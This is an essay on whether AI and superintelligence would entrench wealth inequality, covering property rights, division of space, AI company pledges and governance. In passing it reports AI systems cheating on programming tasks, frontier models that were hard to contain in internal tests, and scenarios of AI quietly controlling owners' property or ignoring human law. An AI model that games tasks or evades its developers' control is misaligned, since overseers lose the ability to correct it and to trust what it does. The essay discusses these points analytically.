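The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect inequality to grow. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, they argue that the economist Thomas Piketty, who warned that wealth would keep accumulating in few hands, was wrong about the past but may have described the future with AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, lists their premises in *Dos Capital*: capital earns high returns, larger investors get better opportunities, AI and robots can replace all human labour, governments redistribute little, and everyone respects private property on any scale. If these premises hold, inequality grows without limit, and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, approaches 1.

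Even a slight advantage for large investors would have this effect. If small fortunes grew by 100% a year and large ones by 110%, a ratio of ten to one between a large fortune and a small one would become sixteen to one after ten years and more than a thousand to one after a hundred.

Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but he doubts several premises that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. For example, he doubts that humans would keep owning most of the capital, or that they would still make sensible decisions about it when AI could outthink them.

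Inheritance might still break up fortunes. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, each grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the fortune. Alexander doubts this would matter much, because some rich families would stay small and people who never die leave no estate. He suggests the more interesting gaps might open between generations. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million after that year. People born centuries later, when growth had slowed, might never catch up with that saver, let alone with the billionaires.

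A small tax would undo nearly all of this if it lasted long enough. Suppose everyone earns the same return on their wealth and spends the same share of it, and a government takes 1% of all wealth each year and divides it equally. Someone who began with a million times the average would have about 44 times the average after a thousand years, and 1.3 times after fifteen hundred. An underclass would therefore be permanent only if governments refused even a small tax for a very long time.

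Laine thinks they might refuse. *The Great Leveler*, a history he cites, concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, the collapse of states and plague, and hardly ever from deliberate political choice. But democracies are too young for anyone to know what a light tax would do over a thousand years. Alexander thinks it fairly likely that governments would step in. He suggests that voters may tolerate billionaires while capitalism drives growth, but be less patient with "immortal unemployed plutocrats". Other writers add that people often oppose redistribution because they think wealth rewards hard work or because they hope to be rich themselves, and that AI would weaken both reasons.

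### Whether property rights would survive

All of this assumes that the law would still decide who owns what. Some people on LessWrong find this absurd. One of them argues that property has always depended on force and that a superintelligence would have more of it than any state. The Spanish, for example, took the Aztecs' gold because they had the force to do so. Several AI systems might respect one another's property, as countries respect treaties, without respecting ours. And an AI that cared about people would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when its makers switched it on.

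Alexander replied that he was defending one possibility among several. He agrees that a hostile AI would leave nobody with anything, and that a deeply moral AI might share everything out, though he sees little reason for companies to build a deeply moral one. But he thinks AI might instead behave like a good remote worker, following its written instructions, obeying the law and deferring to a board or a government. Owners and officials would then ask it how to get through the transition safely. Few of them would want to abolish money, and events would move too fast for anyone else to organise a revolution.

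Critics answered that AI systems that cheat on programming tasks have clearly not absorbed their written instructions. Another reader pointed out that new technology has often helped a new elite push out the old one. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that Alexander helped write, a small committee ends up overseeing the AI, and the reader thought this committee had replaced shareholders as the ruling class. Alexander replied that such a committee would need the support of many people who are already rich or powerful, and that they would probably keep money for the same reasons they keep it now.

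Ranks would therefore freeze as Laine describes only in a fairly narrow set of futures. The AI would have to be obedient enough to protect owners, but not under any one person's command. If one person commanded it, everyone else's shares would be worth only what that person allowed.

Even in those futures, galaxies would start out without owners. As Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) notes, international law describes space as "the province of all mankind", and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory there. Rights to a factory might survive the arrival of superintelligence through inertia, but governments would have to create rights to a galaxy, so they could choose who received them.

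### Whether owners would keep their place

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that owning capital would be enough to keep people at the top. He compares today's owners with the aristocrats who held most of the wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution and later lost their rank to people who understood industry better.

In Britain, aristocrats lost their place at the top slowly and unevenly. Landowners still made up more than half of the very richest people until about 1880, a century after steam power began to transform manufacturing. Then cheap American grain drove down rents, and governments, with voters' support, began to tax large inheritances more heavily. What a family owned also mattered. The Grosvenors, whose fields became Mayfair and Belgravia in London, are still among the richest families in the country.

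Equally good AI advisers would remove the aristocrats' main handicap, since an owner who knew nothing about industry could follow the AI's advice. But the owner would depend on the AI completely, as an idle landlord depends on a steward. If the AI had aims of its own, humans might keep legal title to their property but lose control of it.

AI systems might also become owners. *AI Rights for Human Safety* uses game theory to argue that letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages would give both them and humans more to gain from trade. Without such rights, it argues, each side would do best by disempowering or destroying the other. Mowshowitz worries that AI systems would be the best investors and so would end up with nearly all the capital, even if nobody stole anything from a human.

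Large human fortunes might threaten small ones too. One LessWrong reader argues that "property is power", and that beyond a certain point the rich use their wealth to take more, often legally, by paying for laws that suit them. AI could make this easier. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* points out that those who can spend the most on computing power for an AI's thinking will have greater cognitive abilities than anyone else. That undermines the assumption of equally good advisers. If a billionaire and a pensioner each spent 1% of their wealth on advice, the billionaire's AI could think many thousands of times as long about how to win a lawsuit or write a contract.

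Distance would make small owners still harder to protect. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes two trading partners, Andy and Earl, who live so far apart that Earl would keep his side of a bargain for two million years before he could respond to Andy's cheating. Warning Andy's other partners might take even longer. Collecting taxes would be just as hard, so the 1% levy would work only on owners within reach. One proposed solution is to put an AI on every spacecraft sent to settle a new place, with orders to enforce the rules wherever it goes. Those AI systems could protect a small owner from a large one, but whoever wrote their orders would have more power than any owner.

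### What it would cost to be poor among the very rich

Mowshowitz sees little harm in inequality in itself. He asks why anyone with a million dollars and a nice apartment should mind that somebody else has the Andromeda galaxy. He would accept Larry Page's heirs owning galaxies if everyone else could enjoy $10 million a year in peace. He cites a recent meta-analysis in *Nature*, which concluded that economic inequality is not by itself associated with worse well-being or mental health.

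On this view, poorer people lose mostly pride, and perhaps only a little. The Americans Luttmer studied reacted mainly to neighbours with as much education as themselves, not to everyone who was richer. Alexander notes that the world has about 3,000 billionaires and the galaxy has 400 billion stars. The richest people might settle on their own world, and someone living in the year 10,000 might never meet anyone with a different level of wealth.

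Laine worries instead that a society loses its vitality when nobody born outside the ruling families can change anything important, even if everyone is well fed. Sport, friendship and local politics would still let people distinguish themselves. But an ambitious person might want to affect the wider world, and wouldn't be satisfied with a prize for something that no longer mattered to it.

In July 2026 a critic on LessWrong argued that the poor would lose years of life. Living, thinking and computing consume usable energy, and the universe has a limited supply. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much of it as one galaxy, so their owner could live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. Another writer compares an unequal division of the universe to the rich taking all the firewood and leaving the poor to freeze in a winter that is a hundred billion years away.

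This is a better objection than envy because it is about what people would have rather than how they would compare. But it is weaker for anyone who wants to go on living much as humans do now. If people could store the Sun's remaining output without loss, it would supply all eight billion of us with the 100 watts a human body uses for more than a trillion trillion years. A single person with a whole galaxy would have enough for about 10<sup>45</sup> years. Nobody knows whether ordinary matter lasts that long. Experiments show only that protons survive for at least about 10<sup>34</sup> years on average, and if they eventually decay, the matter in a thousand galaxies would decay at the same rate as the matter in one.

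The objection is stronger for people who want enormous minds or enough descendants to fill their galaxy, because they would use far more energy than a human body does. For them, a thousand times the resources could mean a thousand times as much life.

The critic also points out that poverty kills people in rich countries today, through rationed medicine, homelessness and untreated illness, although the poor there live better than their ancestors did. People in a much richer future might likewise die because they couldn't afford a treatment nobody has yet imagined. This seems to me more serious than the end of the stars, since it could happen within a normal lifetime. But a guaranteed right to treatment would prevent it without making people equal.

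### The scramble before the music stops

The belief that ranks will freeze can do harm even if it is false. People who expect to keep for ever whatever they hold when AGI arrives have a strong reason to grab as much as they can beforehand. The critic expects them to make reckless bets, cut corners and fight safety rules that might delay their gains, and already sees signs of this in jokes about escaping the permanent underclass.

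Some investors talk as if they could literally buy galaxies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, founder of the investment firm Situational Awareness, said he was saving money to do so, according to Landymore (2026), *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*.

A rough estimate by another writer shows how strong the temptation could be. The world's assets are worth about $500 trillion, and the reachable universe contains enough matter for about 20 billion galaxies the size of ours. If those galaxies together were worth as much as everything people own today, each would cost about $25,000. Someone with average wealth, about $60,000, could buy two. Elon Musk, who became the first dollar trillionaire when SpaceX listed on the stock market in June 2026, could buy 40 million. The writer also gives a lower price of $250, arguing that a future government would probably cancel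 any sale for less.

Anyone who believed these prices would see donating $25,000 as giving up a galaxy. But the saver gets the galaxy only if humanity survives, the law still protects today's shares, governments decide to sell galaxies, and no later government reverses the sale. Spending a thousand dollars to make humanity's survival more likely would help everyone who hopes to own anything later. It would do little for the saver's own rank, though, so someone who cared mostly about rank would rather buy shares.

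People join the scramble for wealth for different reasons. Someone afraid of hunger would stop if they had a reliable guarantee of comfort. Someone afraid of being powerless would also need a vote that still counted. Only those who want to finish ahead of others would continue after receiving both. The scramble would therefore shrink if people believed the guarantees, although some of the richest and most competitive investors might be the last to leave it.

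### Who would get the galaxies

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that six forecasters published in July 2026, describes a future in which most things go well. America and China agree in 2029 not to race, companies in many countries share their research, and nobody builds a superintelligence until 2040. The forecasters aim, among other things, to prevent a tiny group from commanding the world's only army of superintelligences. World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who did some of the writing, reports that every person receives a dividend of $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035.

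The authors put the division of space in an epilogue and a supplement because, Alexander says, they were afraid of putting off policymakers in Washington with a discussion of which type of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies. In the epilogue, people receive claims on space and may trade them for assets on Earth. The rich buy many of the claims, so wealth from before AGI turns into permanent ownership of much of the cosmos. Everyone else is rich by 2026 standards.

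The LessWrong critic would count the whole scenario as extraordinarily lucky, better than at least 95% of likely futures, but refuses to call this part acceptable. Politicians may read the epilogue, and the critic fears that "an underclass is fine if everyone is rich" will soon become "an underclass is fine". The scenario distinguishes the policies it recommends from the effects it predicts, so its authors may not want the unequal ending, but they did choose the rule that allows the trades.

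If claims to galaxies can be traded, someone with modest wants can sell their claim and live splendidly on the money, while the buyer gets room for an enormous project. Both gain if the seller understands what the claim is worth. But the same trades would also let someone who wants to own more than everybody else achieve that.

The critic compares the plan with Russia's voucher privatisation. From 1992 the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher that they could sell or exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold cheaply during ruinous inflation, and within a decade a few men controlled much of the country's industry. Trade in vouchers was only part of the cause. The rules let managers and workers acquire majority stakes in their own firms, and the managers often took control. Several of the largest oil and metal companies went to well-connected bankers in 1995, after the government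 borrowed money from them against its shares and let them run the auctions. A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped those deals. Insiders were therefore as much of a problem as free trade, and a sale of galaxies would also have insiders.

The AI Futures Project's supplement mentions a waiting period before people could sell their claims, though it calls even this somewhat paternalistic. The United States tried something similar after 1887, dividing many Native American reservations into private plots that owners could not sell for 25 years. Much of that land passed to settlers once the restrictions ended. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934, although most of the loss was land the government had declared surplus.

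The critic would forbid the sale of space claims altogether, along with long leases and loans secured on them. The law already treats some things this way, including human organs and most American pension rights. A closer precedent is Alaska, where Congress settled Native land claims in 1971 by creating companies whose shares the Native owners could not sell for twenty years. Congress later extended the ban unless a company's shareholders voted to lift it. Such a rule would keep people from losing their claims through desperation, trickery or short-sightedness. It would also stop a collector from buying a million times more than anyone else, though a collector with enough power might find other ways to get it. But someone who didn't want a galaxy could never exchange it for something better.

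Another approach is to leave most of space unallocated. The supplement suggests handing out 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. The critic would first allocate everything within 1,000 light years, then hold a new competition or civic process for each further shell of the same thickness. The first sphere contains only about ten million stars, or one for every 800 people, and it would take roughly sixteen million rounds to reach the limit of where we can travel. The shells would therefore have to get thicker, but the principle is sensible. People who lost the first round could hope to win a later one, and a lead at the moment AGI arrived would matter far less, so people would compete less fiercely for it.

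Later rounds would need protection from the winners of earlier ones. A reader pointed out that people could clone themselves to collect more shares. The critic would count all of a person's clones as one claimant, but someone who raised a million loyal children would be a harder case. People with more computing power would also argue their case better in each round.

Forethought likewise recommends delaying decisions about space and making any new form of global government explicitly temporary. *Carving up the future* gives a historical reason for patience. Within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line that divided the lands outside Christian rule between them. They had no proper map, and there was no agreement that he had found a new continent. The line is why Brazilians speak Portuguese, but France, England and the Netherlands never accepted it and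 took large parts of the Americas. A hasty division can shape the future for centuries and still fail to protect both the people who signed it and those already living there.

Neither a ban on sales nor a delay would stop an owner who wanted to be obeyed from filling even a single galaxy with people made to serve. The epilogue therefore includes universal rights. The supplement, as a reader quotes it in *AI 2040 Plan A*, concedes that it may take a superintelligence to work out what counts as torture or slavery. That definition could matter more to someone created to obey than how many galaxies each owner had.

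The epilogue also sets aside 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. The critic thinks this is unlikely to happen and would be easy to cheat, because people would learn to perform whatever the judges rewarded. The incentive would probably attract some of the wrong people, including those who give to be admired. The 10% might do more good through the choices of those who received it than as an incentive. It would come to about two billion galaxies, and any sincere winner could give their share to people who had none.

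## What those who now control advanced AI have promised and done

Nobody controls a superintelligence yet, but the people who run the leading AI companies have already had to decide how much of their new wealth to give away and how much authority to share. Their decisions are the closest thing to direct evidence of how someone who controlled a superintelligence would behave. The evidence is limited because these people still need staff, customers, investors and the goodwill of governments, and a future controller might need none of them.

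### Anthropic's pledges

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in an essay of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and said that he and his six co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The company repeated the pledge on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, but called it voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom.

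Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November. At that price the pledge is worth $112 billion, and a founder who fulfilled it would still have about $4 billion. The founders can't sell most of their shares yet. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), they may be able to sell some around May 2027 and the rest by November 2027 at the latest.

Amodei has already given some shares away. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, notes that 4.6 million of the 245 million shares listed under Amodei's name are in donor-advised funds. These are charitable accounts from which the donor recommends grants, with no deadline for making them. Amodei no longer owns those shares, though he still votes them. They amount to about 2% of his total, compared with the 80% he has promised.

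Anthropic has also made a firmer commitment by putting 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which could support charities or directly pay groups such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The shares were worth about $74 billion on 23 November. But Anthropic owns the fund outright and has announced no timetable for spending the money. Canelakes also reports that about half of the staff take part in a donation programme in which the company adds up to three shares for each one an employee pledges.

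Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50%. If each step is 50% above the last, a hundredfold rise in value would pass eleven steps, and the fund could end up with about 27% of the company. This is unusual among AI companies' promises because the public's share would grow with the company's success. However, the board could also decide to add nothing.

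The gifts already under way are much smaller. They include $50 million for charities around San Francisco, $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits. Together they come to about 0.5% of the fund's value.

### OpenAI's profit cap and its foundation

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a company to raise money and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could get back at most a hundred times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would receive everything above the caps. The caps were legal terms of the investment, so they were more binding than a founder's pledge.

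OpenAI's profit cap lasted six years. In October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI replaced the capped company with one that has ordinary shares and no limit on profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, points out that only the Foundation appoints the board. The Foundation also has a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had argued that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many strong competitors.

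The new arrangement is better for charity if OpenAI becomes merely a very large company, and worse if it comes to own much of the world economy, which is the case the caps were for. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the caps would have let investors take $1 trillion in all. If the company eventually returned $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, while 26% of the shares would bring it $130 billion. If the company returned $100 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $99 trillion under the caps, compared with $26 trillion now. The two arrangements break even at about $1.35 trillion. These figures leave out the nonprofit's right to extra shares, which would narrow the gap in the $100 trillion case.

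The Foundation is already enormous. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its 2025 grants at about $41 million, or 0.025% of its year-end holdings. The comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation got its shares only in October. Its giving has since sped up. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million of it. The approvals come to 0.6% of its holdings, somewhat more than billionaires typically give in a year.

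### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a stronger promise in *The Windfall Clause*. A company would sign a binding agreement to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large relative to world output. If the threshold were 1% of world output, a company would owe nothing until it earned more than $1 trillion in a year, several times what any company has ever earned.

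O'Keefe and his colleagues thought the proposal's main attraction was that a company that considers such profits unlikely gives up almost nothing by signing, and gains goodwill from the public, governments and its own staff. A company that did make such profits would then owe a great deal, so the promise would have to be legally enforceable.

No leading AI company appears to have adopted the clause. Anthropic's fund resembles it in growing with the company's success, but is at the board's discretion. OpenAI has abolished its cap, which, like the clause, reserved the highest returns for charity. The lack of signatures doesn't prove that executives want to keep a windfall, since investors might object, rivals might not sign, and hardly anyone has pressed the companies to sign. But an executive who expected to share a windfall anyway would lose little by making the promise binding.

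A court could enforce the clause only while the company still obeyed courts. The clause could make the owners of a very rich company share, but it would be little use against someone who controlled a superintelligence and had nothing to fear from the law.

### Generosity, reputation, law and cheap promises

Other people who control AI companies have made similar pledges. Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012 and Altman in 2024. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan said in 2015 that they would give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lifetimes, through a company they control. None of these promises is legally binding. Like those of Anthropic's founders, they should be judged by how much money the donor has given and whether the donor still decides what happens to it.

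Some of the generosity is probably real. Jared Kaplan, another of Anthropic's founders, recalls that he and Amodei discussed which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students sharing a car, long before either was rich (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Someone who wanted only praise could also have promised much less than 80%.

Reputation may matter too. A company that warns the public about concentrated wealth would look bad if its founders kept all of theirs, and a pledge may help it recruit idealistic staff and calm politicians who might otherwise tax it. This motive would be enough as long as the founders needed other people's good opinion. If Bottan and colleagues are right that people care much more about looking rich than about feeling rich, publicly giving away $100 billion might even satisfy a desire for status.

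The OpenAI Foundation has its stake more because of the law than because OpenAI's leaders wanted to share. Charities can't simply hand their assets to private investors, and two attorneys general had the power to challenge the restructuring, so the leaders had to leave the nonprofit with something of great value.

By the end of 2027 the founders of Anthropic will be free to sell their shares, and anyone will be able to compare their gifts with their pledge. Until then, it is hard to tell whether the pledge is sincere. If they give away most of their wealth, that will be good evidence that very rich people in AI share wealth when they don't have to. It will be much weaker evidence that they share power, because a founder can give away 98% of the shares they held at the listing and still keep an equal say in how the founders cast their controlling vote.

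### The fear of one person in control

OpenAI's founders worried from the beginning that one person might control advanced AI. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI partly as a counterweight to Google's laboratory DeepMind, wrote in a 2016 email that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. The email later became public through his lawsuit against OpenAI.

In 2017 OpenAI's founders began to distrust one another. They had agreed that they needed a company to raise enough money, but not on who would run it. Musk proposed that he would "unequivocally have initial control", and said that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or more people. In September Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He warned that the plan gave Musk a path to absolute control of AGI, even though Musk had said he didn't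 want it, and that it was unwise to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was really his main motive.

Musk replied that he'd had enough, and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. He left the board in 2018 and later founded a rival, xAI. OpenAI has since said that when the founders discussed succession, Musk talked about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI said this while opposing him in court, which is a reason for caution.

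The emails show that these founders took the danger seriously years before they had anything dangerous. They all wanted to prevent an AI dictatorship, but that didn't settle who should have control, because each could see his own control as the way to prevent somebody else's dictatorship. Musk may have wanted control because he feared Google and trusted himself, which would make him closer to the frightened controller than to the domineering one.

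In notes from 2017 that court filings made public, Brockman asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars. Wanting a billion dollars is common in Silicon Valley and isn't evidence of wanting to rule, but the notes suggest that even a charity's founders can have mixed motives.

### Who can remove the head of an AI company

| Company | Who has the power to replace its head |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board. A trust picks most of the directors, and the founders normally decide who fills the other seats |
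| OpenAI | The board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | The board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the shareholders' votes |
| Meta | In practice only Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | In practice only Musk, who holds a majority of the votes |
| Microsoft | The board. No shareholder has anything close to a majority |

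Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most questions that go to shareholders, however few ordinary shares they own. If most of them can't agree, the share follows the public's vote, and it disappears if fewer than three founders remain (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). In its prospectus, Anthropic justifies this by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in Ya Libnan, 2026, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*), but most people who want control of a powerful company could make the same claim about themselves.

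The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which it uses to elect most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's legal form lets directors weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't make them answer to the public, and that the trust is meant to provide this accountability. The trust has five seats, one of them empty. Its members include Ben Bernanke, who used to run the US Federal Reserve, and Neil Shah, who runs a health charity. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the members have no financial stake through the trust's share and no authority over daily business.

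Someone who wanted to take over Anthropic would therefore need the agreement, or the inattention, of about a dozen people. That is better than needing only one person, but the public elects none of them. The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust is secret. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, presumes that the agreement lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. According to the same post, four of the board's seven seats belonged to the trust shortly before the listing, but one of those four was vacant. The trust's directors held three of six votes, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust could gain a majority by filling the seat, but its check on the company is weaker until it does.

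In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. The episode shows that a board can have the legal right to remove a leader and still fail to do it. It doesn't show that employees would have followed Altman in anything, because they stood to lose a great deal of money if the company collapsed, and many thought the board had explained itself badly. When OpenAI's restructuring took effect in 2025, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee.

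Other shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg at Meta or Musk at SpaceX, though either man could lose control through a court order or a new law, or by selling shares. If either company built the first superintelligence, its leader would face fewer formal checks on his decisions than the leaders of the other companies in the table.

### The US government's demand

Governments can override all of these arrangements, and in 2026 the US government tried to. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 it told the company to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did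 not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) covers the facts up to that summer. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's contractors, or perhaps use a Cold War law to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. An hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

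OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night. Altman said the agreement respected similar principles on surveillance and weapons, though OpenAI accepted the wording about lawful uses that Anthropic had rejected.

Courts have disagreed about the measures against Anthropic. In March Judge Rita Lin suspended them but said the department was free to choose another supplier (Lin, 2026). On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. But the department had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that exclusion by two votes to one. The majority thought that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*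 (2026). The dissenting judge answered that openly enforcing restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

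Each side could say it was resisting a concentration of power. The government answers to voters, while a private company that decides what an army may do answers to very few people. But a government that can punish any supplier who refuses has removed one obstacle to its own abuse of AI. Limiting the government to lawful uses helps only if someone can stop officials from interpreting the law as they please. Hadshar's worry about an army that obeys a head of state rather than the law applies here, although neither side proposed such an army.

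Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence about its motives than a pledge, because it put at risk an agreement worth up to $200 million and potentially a lot of other business. The refusal doesn't show that the company would give up its own power, because the two restrictions limited what the government could do with Claude, not what Anthropic could. The restrictions were also only contract terms. Lin found that Anthropic could neither see how the department used the model nor enforce the limits technically, so the veto that Hegseth objected to was weaker than it sounded.

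### Keeping the strongest models inside

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

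The stated reason is safety, and there is no need to doubt that the employees mean it. A model that escapes its developers' control could do far more harm if it has a billion users than if only the company uses it, and the developers can't recall a model they have published. But a company that kept its best model to itself would also be the only one able to use the world's best system for science, programming and strategy, including to build the next model. Employees acting purely from caution could therefore make the first premise of the argument for hoarding true.

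OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. This admission matters because a model that its developers can't control may endanger everyone even if only they use it. It also suggests a way to tell caution from hoarding. A cautious company should be willing to limit its own use of the model as well as the public's, and to let outsiders inspect what it has, while a company that wanted an advantage would withhold the model from others and use it as much as it could.

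### Could a company head turn a model to personal ends?

The share structures and trusts matter only if they would withstand attempts to get round them. In the LessWrong debate about property rights, Scott Alexander argued that a chief executive would find it very hard to make a company's AI serve him personally. The written rules that developers train their models to follow don't tell the AI to obey the chief executive in everything. Anyone trying to change that would have to get past the safety staff, the shareholders and the government, all of whom would object. The exchange used Altman as its example, but the argument isn't specific to him, and nobody presented evidence that he or anyone else plans to do this.

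Alexander thinks few people would want to try. The head of a leading AI company can expect to become one of the richest people in history legally, and would be trading that for a good chance of prison. He grants that people who run such companies are already extraordinarily ambitious, but says this would take someone far more megalomaniacal. He compares the plan to that of a hospital director who wants the staff to poison the patients he dislikes, and whose authority over everyone in the building would not help him much.

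His critics replied that a trillion dollars is nothing next to ruling the world. That is plausible for someone with a strong dominance motive. They also said that a leader wouldn't need to hide the plan from the whole company. Stalin rose largely by appointing people who were loyal to him. Staff who would have refused the whole plan may accept it as a series of steps, each with a respectable justification. One critic also asked who would design the board that the AI is supposed to obey.

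Alexander answered that two or three groups of OpenAI's safety researchers had left, criticised Altman in public and founded competitors, so Altman didn't seem to have the control over people that such a plan would require. Stalin had most of his critics killed, which a chief executive can't do. If a leader replaced the safety staff with loyalists, people would ask why, and the loyalists would have to be extremely competent, because a mistake might destroy the leader along with everyone else. The company would also need a lead so large that no rival or government could intervene.

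Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which supports Alexander's view. But in the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, nearly the whole staff sided with a leader against the board that was meant to restrain him, which supports Alexander's critics. Employees who leave a company also stop being a check on it. The obstacles Alexander describes would weaken if AI replaced most of the employees or one company pulled far ahead of its rivals.

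Alexander concedes that a leader might succeed with the help of part of the existing elite, such as officials and large shareholders. That would still leave a small group in charge, and nobody would be able to remove it.

One critic thought the focus on a rogue chief executive was a distraction from the risk that a whole company might use its AI to its own advantage against the rest of the world. Employees who would stop one person from betraying them might have much less reason to stop a plan that made them all rich and powerful. The published rules wouldn't rule this out, because companies have lied before when it benefited them. The safety staff and shareholders would benefit from such a plan, so of the three groups Alexander relies on, only the government would still have a reason to object.
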